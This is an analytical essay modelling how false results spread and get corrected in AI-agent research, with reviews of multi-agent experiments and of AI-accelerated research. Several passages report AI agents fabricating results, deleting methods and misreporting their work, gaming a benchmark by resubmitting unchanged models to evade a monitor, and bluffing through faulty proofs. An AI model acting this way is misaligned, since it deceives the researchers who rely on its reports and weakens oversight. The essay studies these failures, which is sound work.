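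### A reproduction number with correction

Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, add two states to the epidemic model. An exposed agent has received the claim but hasn't repeated it, and a corrected agent has rejected it and still has the evidence against it. If all agents are alike, the reproduction number is

R = share not already corrected × chance that an exposed agent adopts the claim × exposures per link × λ

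They proved that the usual threshold of R = 1 holds in the model's equations, and that accuracy and safety can conflict. Suppose 32 agents are each right 65% of the time, and each takes a majority vote with its neighbours. To reach 90% accuracy, each agent needs at least 16 neighbours. If an agent that adopts a false claim exposes each neighbour to it 0.12 times on average, and exposed agents adopt it more than 52% of the time, no network can reach 90% accuracy and keep R below 1. The conflict goes away if each agent divides a fixed amount of communication among its neighbours, because R then doesn't depend on the number of neighbours.

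These proofs describe averages, which small groups follow less closely. In 21,000 simulations with 32 agents, the chance of a large outbreak rose gradually with R and didn't jump at 1. For one set of values, the chance was 4.6% at an R of 0.64 and 19.6% at an R of 1.20.

The experiment with real agents tested much less than the theory covers. Six copies of the model Grok 4.3 answered 36 invented questions, each with two possible answers, in networks where each agent had two, four or five neighbours. In every network, an average of a third of the immediate neighbours exposed to the false claim accepted it (0.67 of two, 1.33 of four and 1.67 of five).

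That third came from the experiment's design. The researchers told each agent how reliable its own source was, from 74% to 90%, and that a neighbour's report was 80% reliable. In all 420 decisions, the agents went with the more reliable source or, when the two were equally reliable, said they were unsure. Two of the six sources were less reliable than a neighbour's report, so a third of exposed agents adopted the claim. The experiment confirms that more neighbours mean more exposures, but it doesn't measure how readily agents accept false claims in ordinary use. Each agent also answered only once, so none could adopt the claim and later drop it.

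### Correction along a chain

Agents can also correct each other. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics, including photosynthesis, black holes and the Roman Empire. Each agent saw the question and all previous answers, then wrote its own. The researchers broke the 1,250 answers into individual claims and tracked each claim from one agent to the next.

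| Outcome | First to second agent | Second to third agent | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 31.8% | 38.6% | 35.2% |
| Weakened | 18.5% | 20.4% | 19.4% |
| Kept | 24.7% | 17.9% | 21.3% |
| Amplified | 8.9% | 5.6% | 7.3% |
| Deleted | 10.6% | 12.1% | 11.4% |
| Other | 5.5% | 5.4% | 5.4% |

Correction was about five times as common as amplification. In the three-agent chains, a score for unsupported content fell from 0.42 to 0.27. But factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 78.9% to 76.9%, partly because later agents removed or spoiled some true claims.

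Some of the improvement may be due to differences between the models. The averages show that GPT-5.3 always came first in these chains, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 third, so a later position also meant a different model. A separate comparison of model orders suggests that some of the correction was real, since GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 when it went first and 0.33 when it went last.

Errors mostly shrank in these chains but reached nearly every agent in the experiment by Xie and colleagues. A likely reason is that the models' training data covered photosynthesis in detail but not whether a particular data source had moved. New research findings are more like the data source's move, because they can't have been in the training data. The correction rates in the table are therefore probably too high for research.

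### False claims that outlast their source

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, built a setting more like a research literature. Agents had private memories and could search a shared collection of web pages. Some agents promoted false claims. Any agent that accepted one published an article supporting it, which others could find. The study covered 540 false claims, ten models and three network shapes.

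Up to 96.0% of the other agents accepted the claims. Acceptance barely fell after the promoters stopped, because their articles and the other agents' memories remained. This persistence resembles the continued citation of retracted papers. The best countermeasure reduced acceptance from 84.4% to 27.8%. The initial spread is probably much greater than it would be for an ordinary error, because a researcher who makes an honest mistake doesn't usually campaign for it.

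### Agents that build on each other's papers

*AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025), an early experiment with agents doing research, gave AI agents their own preprint server. The agents were asked to find prompting methods that would improve the score of a small model, GPT-4o mini, on 500 mathematics problems. Before writing each paper, they read five of the agents' earlier papers and five from a server for human researchers.

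Over 40 papers, the best score rose from 70.2% to 78.2%. It levelled off at about 73.8% when the agents couldn't see earlier agent papers, so building on unvalidated work helped. Three groups of agents working in parallel and sharing their papers reached 76.2% after seven papers, while a single group needed 23 papers to reach that score. A paper took about 80 minutes on average and cost about $3.

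Some of the papers reported results that their experiments hadn't produced. The system had sometimes deleted the core of a method while trying to fix a coding error, or made up plausible scores. Schmidgall and Moor checked the code and output by hand before reporting any scores, so invented results shouldn't have inflated the figures above. But agents could read a new paper as soon as it reached the server, and Schmidgall and Moor don't count how many papers were wrong or how many later ones used them. The harm may have been small, because each new method was tested on the 500 problems, where a bad idea borrowed from a false paper would have scored badly.

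In two case studies for *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. An orchestrating agent delegated work to subagents and had instructions to double-check it. The researchers found five cases in which subagents invented or misrepresented results. The orchestrator caught all five, and none reached the final drafts.

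This evidence is encouraging but limited. The researchers reviewed the logs and code, but the count would leave out any misreport that both they and the orchestrator missed. Even if they missed none, five catches out of five are statistically compatible with an orchestrator that misses up to 45% of misreports. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), which analysed 800 attempts at research tasks, concluded that agents generally can't check what they produced against what they found. The unsupported numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found in finished agent papers also suggest that such checks often fail or don't happen.

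The orchestrators were much less successful with errors of reasoning. The original authors rejected both papers, and one objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed. The AI reviewers had raised much the same objection. The agents mostly responded to such criticism by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of rethinking the research, so detecting a problem was not enough to fix it, as in the experiment by Xie and colleagues.

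### How much applies to real research

Most of these experiments measure whether a claim passes from one agent to the next, which is closest to τ. They provide little evidence about the survival share s, because agents read each other's messages almost immediately. Compared with a real line of research, this leaves hardly any time for a claim to be tested against the world or for people to lose interest in it.

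The groups are also too small to measure R well. In a team of four, a claim can reach at most three other agents, so an R of 2 and an R of 20 can both end in 100% adoption. Most of the experiments follow one false claim at a time, so they can't measure what share of results ends up contaminated when new errors keep being introduced.

The biggest gap in these experiments may be the absence of errors that no available check can detect, since researchers can only insert a false claim deliberately if they already know it is false. Short experiments may exaggerate how far false claims spread because they leave little time for correction, but using tasks with known answers makes errors look easier to find than they are in research.

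A better experiment would let agents work on a real research question for many generations of papers, and would record which earlier results each conclusion needs, not just which papers the agents read. Researchers could run it repeatedly from the same starting point, with and without a known error, and count the later conclusions that change. They would also need to follow errors the agents make on their own, as well as planted ones. By recording when agents release, use and correct each result, researchers could measure the parent age and the validation lag. Varying the pace of work separately from the amount of checking would show how each affects contamination.

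Finding out which results are wrong would be the hardest part. Agreement among AI systems would not show that a result is correct, because, as *Dead Science Walking* (2026) warns, systems that draw on the same biased literature could share an error. Checking the results would require replications or tests on data that the agents had never seen. Complete records would help, but when *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) used AI auditors to look for incorrect claims in research logs, the auditors still missed errors when the relevant evidence was hard to locate.

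Researchers running this experiment would need to trace about 280 separate errors to estimate R to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, using the values in the running example, where R is 0.6. They would need more if a few results attracted most of the use. At AgentRxiv's price of $3 a paper, generating the papers would cost much less than establishing which of them were wrong.

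## When faster research makes contamination run away

If AI made a field ten times as fast at everything, its contaminated share c would stay the same, because the validation lag and the parent age would both shrink to a tenth and leave the survival share s unchanged. The field would publish ten times as many wrong results each month, but also ten times as many results overall. Faster research makes the literature less reliable only when validation speeds up less than the use of new results.

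### The critical speed-up

Let x be the factor by which researchers produce and build on results faster than before. If the validation lag stays at L, the mean parent age falls from A to A/x, so

s = L/(L + A/x)

Since ρ = m × τ × s, contamination runs away when

x > A/((mτ − 1)L)

The right-hand side is the critical speed-up. This is an original derivation from the balance equation, and it applies only if mτ is above 1. Otherwise no speed-up can make contamination run away, because ρ can't exceed mτ. mτ is above 1 in about 15% of combinations of values from the ranges estimated earlier from published measurements, if every value is equally likely on a logarithmic scale.

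In the running example, mτ is 1.2 and A equals L, so the critical speed-up is 5. The table uses a primary error rate of 5%.

| Speed-up x | ρ if m = 3 | c if m = 3 | c if m = 2 | c if m = 3, two independent sources per need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 11.3% | 8.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 0.80 | 18.1% | 10.0% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 1.00 | 33.1% | 13.1% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 1.09 | 42.8% | 15.2% | 5.1% |
| No limit | 1.20 | 54.7% | 18.6% | 5.1% |

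With two essential parents instead of three, faster research at most roughly doubles contamination. With a second independent source for every need, speed makes almost no difference. That protection is weaker if the sources' errors are correlated. At a correlation of 0.5, c is 10.6% with a tenfold speed-up.

Faster research also leaves less time to notice the problem. If the tenfold speed-up happened overnight, c would rise halfway from 11% to 43% in about six months. A field working at the old pace, whose 20-year lag gives it the same ρ, would take about five years.

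If research speeds up by a factor x and validation by a factor v, contamination depends only on x/v. A field that works ten times as fast and finds errors twice as fast has the same contamination as one that works five times as fast with no change in validation.

### When checkers cannot keep up

A constant lag is a generous assumption because it requires checking to keep pace with output. If output rises tenfold and the average wait stays at 24 months, checkers must be getting through ten times as many results. This might describe a test that takes a fixed time but that many laboratories can run in parallel, but not a fixed group of reviewers.

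If the number of checkers is fixed, the lag grows with the backlog. In the earlier example, a single team is busy 80% of the time and checks results in order of arrival. The longer queue and the younger parents together lower the critical speed-up from 5 to 1.19. A large pool of interchangeable checkers can handle a slightly larger speed-up, but above a speed-up of 1.25 it is overloaded and the lag grows without limit. After a tenfold speed-up, ρ would pass 1 in about five months.

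The next table compares this with other assumptions about checking. In the last two rows, checks are quick and find every fault. The last row adds the assumption that 10% of results attract half of all use.

| How checking responds | Critical speed-up | c at x = 2 | c at x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds up with use | None | 11% | 11% |
| Lag stays at 24 months | 5 | 18% | 43% |
| Fixed capacity, oldest first | At most 1.25 | 55% eventually | 55% eventually |
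| Fixed capacity, newest first | 7.5 | 9% | 38% |
| Fixed capacity, most used first | 37.5 | 7% | 11% |

The cumulative knowledge process belongs in the top row because its checking grows in step with output. Its theorems guaranteeing that errors are eliminated therefore hold at any speed, as long as the chance of a check, p, stays the same. If researchers can only do a fixed number of checks per month, p falls in inverse proportion to x. A 3.4-fold speed-up would then lower p from 6/7, which guarantees elimination, to 1/4, where errors can survive however deep the checks go.

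The optimistic and pessimistic models therefore differ mainly in who does the checking. Checking capacity grows with output if whoever builds on a result also checks it, but not if authors leave checking to referees or to a laboratory with a waiting list.

### Which kinds of validation speed up

Faster research speeds up downstream use by definition, but that use exposes an error only if the new work fails in a way that researchers notice. Faulty software may crash, but a faulty claim in a literature review seldom causes a visible failure. AI agents may also be worse than people at recognizing that a failure points to an earlier error. Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2026) report in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* that models asked to prove a false conjecture often cover the gaps with confident, vague arguments. An agent told to extend a faulty result might do the same.

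Computational replication can also keep pace, at least where a computer can settle the question. In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, DeBardeleben (2026) cites a public table of 126 entries that lists the largest known networks of certain kinds. A computer can check each record exactly, and researchers replaced records 192 times between January and early October 2026, a burst that coincided with new AI systems. Proofs are checked less uniformly. OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026, and the Lean software had checked versions of many of them, but the rest may still contain errors.

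AI can also help check ordinary proofs faster. Woodruff and colleagues describe a cryptography preprint that claimed a major breakthrough. An AI reviewer, instructed to criticise and revise its own findings, noticed that the definition required perfect consistency while the construction achieved only statistical consistency. The first human reviewers had missed this fatal flaw. One success doesn't give a detection rate, but it shows that v can rise outside formal mathematics.

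Human judgement is the clearest case of fixed capacity. DeBardeleben points out that a team of agents can make thousands of decisions between human checks, and that reviewing every step would erase much of the advantage of using agents. People can instead choose which decisions to review. If they choose well, this corresponds to the "most used first" row of the table.

Physical experiments are limited in capacity and speed. In an imagined search for a durable material, DeBardeleben has agents propose 10,000 compositions and use simulations to narrow them to forty. The laboratory selects six to make, and the instrument schedule has room for only two. DeBardeleben argues that reasoning cannot supply a measurement nobody has made, in reply to the objection that capable agents should make validation easier because much of it is reasoning. Automated laboratories help where specimens and procedures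 are standard, but less where research depends on fieldwork or a unique facility.

Predictions about AI systems that don't exist yet can't be decisively tested until someone builds the systems. Faster AI progress shortens that wait, so for these predictions v is the speed-up in AI progress. If researchers produced and built on results four times as fast but the next generation of AI arrived only twice as fast, x/v would be 2, and c in the running example would be 18%. The predicted danger may also arrive at the same time as the test.

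Most fields find errors in several of these ways. Suppose a share f of discoveries comes from checks that speed up with use, while the others continue at the old rate. Then

s = 1/(1 + (A/L)(f + (1 − f)/x))

and no speed-up can take ρ above 1 if f is at least (mτ − 1)L/A. This minimum is 1 divided by the critical speed-up, so in the running example it is one fifth. A field doesn't need to accelerate all its validation, only enough of it. At a tenfold speed-up, c is 27% if a fifth of discoveries come from fast checks and 17% if half do.

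This calculation assumes that fast checks have some chance of finding every error. If some errors can be found only through physical experiments, speeding up code tests won't help find them, and when research is very fast, those errors behave almost like undetectable ones.

### How much AI research has sped up

A large speed-up is most likely to appear first in AI research, since much of it happens inside computers. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, studied Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, measured by an index of benchmark scores (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

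The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's assessors found most informative.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), by contrast, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of Google DeepMind's own AI research, with some components becoming automated and humans still involved. A month later the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both claims can be true if AI assistance is replacing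 other sources of progress.

These figures measure progress rather than the rate at which researchers produce results and build on them, so none of them measures x. Output has probably risen more than progress. DeBardeleben cites OpenAI's report that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute is the computing power available for experiments. If compute stayed the same, doubling the rate of progress would take about 3.5 times as much labour.

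METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli mainly argues that the share is less than half after accounting for growth in research compute. For contamination, the cause of the acceleration matters less than how laboratories use the compute, because they need it both to run new experiments and to repeat old ones.

If x is between 1.4 and 3, contamination in the running example is between 14% and 24% with a constant lag, which is higher than before but well short of running away. With a fixed group of checkers who work in order of arrival, contamination runs away even at 1.4. The measured progress is mildly reassuring, because models would probably not be improving faster on benchmarks if most of the findings their developers rely on were wrong. It offers little reassurance about findings that don't affect benchmark scores, including many about safety.

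### Predictions of a widening gap

*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) defines the verification gap as the distance between scientific output and our ability to verify it. The length of the tasks AI agents can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. Mo estimates that if this continues and human verification capacity stays constant, the gap could grow by a factor of roughly 250 to 30,000 within five years.

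The extrapolation treats task length as a measure of output. An agent that can complete tasks twice as long doesn't necessarily produce twice as many results, and it may produce fewer, longer ones. Assuming that human capacity stays constant is reasonable, but assuming the same of total verification capacity is not, since the same agents can run tests. Mo accepts this in the paper's proposals, which include automated checks for routine work and full human review for high-stakes claims.

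The size of the gap also matters less once it is large. If the gap were x/v in the running example, contamination would be about 54% at a factor of 250 and 55% at 30,000, because almost nothing would be validated before use in either case. Passing the critical value of 5 matters more, and at Mo's doubling times that would take only nine to sixteen months. If the forecast's assumptions hold, the alarming period is therefore the first year or so.

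*Dead Science Walking* considers what happens when AI-written papers become evidence for later AI-written papers. The longer this continues without records of where claims came from, the harder it becomes to tell independent evidence from repetition. In the balance equation, two sources count as one when the second only repeats the first. At a tenfold speed-up, this raises c from 5.1%, its value when every need has two independent sources, to 43%.

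The paper also estimates that AI research systems could amplify the literature's bias towards positive findings by a factor of 2.18. This is the product of assumed multipliers of 1.4 for retrieving papers, 1.3 for summarising them and 1.2 for automated evaluation. The multipliers are loosely based on related studies, and no one has measured them in a working system. With the paper's most cautious values, the factor is 1.33. The calculation describes a single pass and has no term for how quickly people find errors, so it can't show whether contamination would run away. The argument about lost independence doesn't depend on this estimate.

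### Alignment research

In some alignment research, validation already speeds up as output grows. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built agents that try to train ten known faults out of language models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Five agents work on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposes a training method and trains a model with it for about half an hour, then a separate program scores the model on three to five benchmarks. The score goes on a forum where the other agents can copy the method.

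Because scoring comes before sharing, an error that the benchmarks can detect has a lag close to zero, however many agents there are. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Building on each other's work seemed to help. In a test on sycophancy, agents closed 23.3% of the gap to a perfect score with the forum and 17.1% without it, though each figure comes from a single run.

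However, the benchmarks are essential parents of every method. If they don't measure what researchers think they do, all of the roughly 150 methods tried for each fault inherit the error, and running more agents only finds more methods that score well on a flawed benchmark. In a blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the researchers wrote that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The paper refers more cautiously to evaluations specified in advance. People still choose the benchmarks, and another language model grades the answers on some of them.

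Chen and colleagues reduce this risk by using several benchmarks from different sources, after finding that methods optimised for one didn't generalise. The methods were much less varied. For sycophancy, 98% used the same basic approach, so a hidden flaw in it would affect almost all of them. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping it would score higher by chance. None of the methods the researchers reported came from the cheating it caught.

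The study leaves out work that is hard to supervise, such as finding out what a model knows but doesn't disclose. Chen and colleagues also warn that harder faults may appear only when agents work for days, and that observing them reliably can take many long runs. Laboratories may therefore improve alignment more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. In the model, the concern is that parents get younger as agents write more, while the lag for the most important errors stays long or grows.

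A further experiment shows how errors could pass between generations of AI. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. If developers relied on this method for every new generation, a fault that the audit couldn't detect might persist from one model to the next, and faster development would expose more generations to it before anyone found it. Earlier work on automated alignment predicts correlated errors on hard-to-check tasks, and judging whether the audit would reveal such a fault is one of those tasks.

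### Comparing remedies

The table applies different remedies to the running example after a tenfold speed-up with a constant lag. These calculations are original and do not include the cost of each remedy.

| Remedy | What it changes | ρ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.09 | 43% |
| Make half as many new mistakes | ε | 1.09 | 36% |
| Halve the validation lag | L | 1.00 | 33% |
| Build on results twice as old | A | 1.00 | 33% |
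| Find a second independent source for one need in three | m | 0.73 | 16% |
| Find half of wrong results on release and the rest at the old rate | s | 0.55 | 10% |

Making agents more careful would help least, because above the threshold careful work can't make contamination rare. Waiting for results to age before using them works as well as halving the lag, but it gives up half of the speed-up in use.

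Checking results on release works far better than halving the lag, although both cut the mean lag to 12 months. When researchers build on results within weeks, an error found after a year has already done most of its harm. A quick automated test that every result must pass before others can use it, like the scoring step that Chen and colleagues used, therefore helps more than a thorough review later. The test has to catch inherited errors too, because a test that detects only new ones would leave ρ much higher.

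Using second sources is the other strong option. This works even for errors that no one can detect on release, but only if the sources are independent, which is hard to ensure when similar models produce both. DeBardeleben suggests reserving some laboratory time for experiments that could overturn the assumptions behind a whole programme. In the model, this lowers the fraction of errors common to all sources.

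Mo proposes that research software should record which conclusions depend on which data, and flag everything downstream when something changes. Faster research makes this more desirable but less effective. At the old pace, instantly notifying everyone whose work directly depended on a result lowered R by a third. At ten times the pace, it lowers R by only 8%, from 1.09 to 1.00, because most use now comes before anyone finds the error. To work well at that pace, the software would have to trace the whole chain of dependants automatically, and agents would have to stop using flagged results at once. The same records would also make it easier to see which results have the most dependants. Checking those first raises the critical speed-up from 7.5 to 37.5 in the fixed-capacity example.
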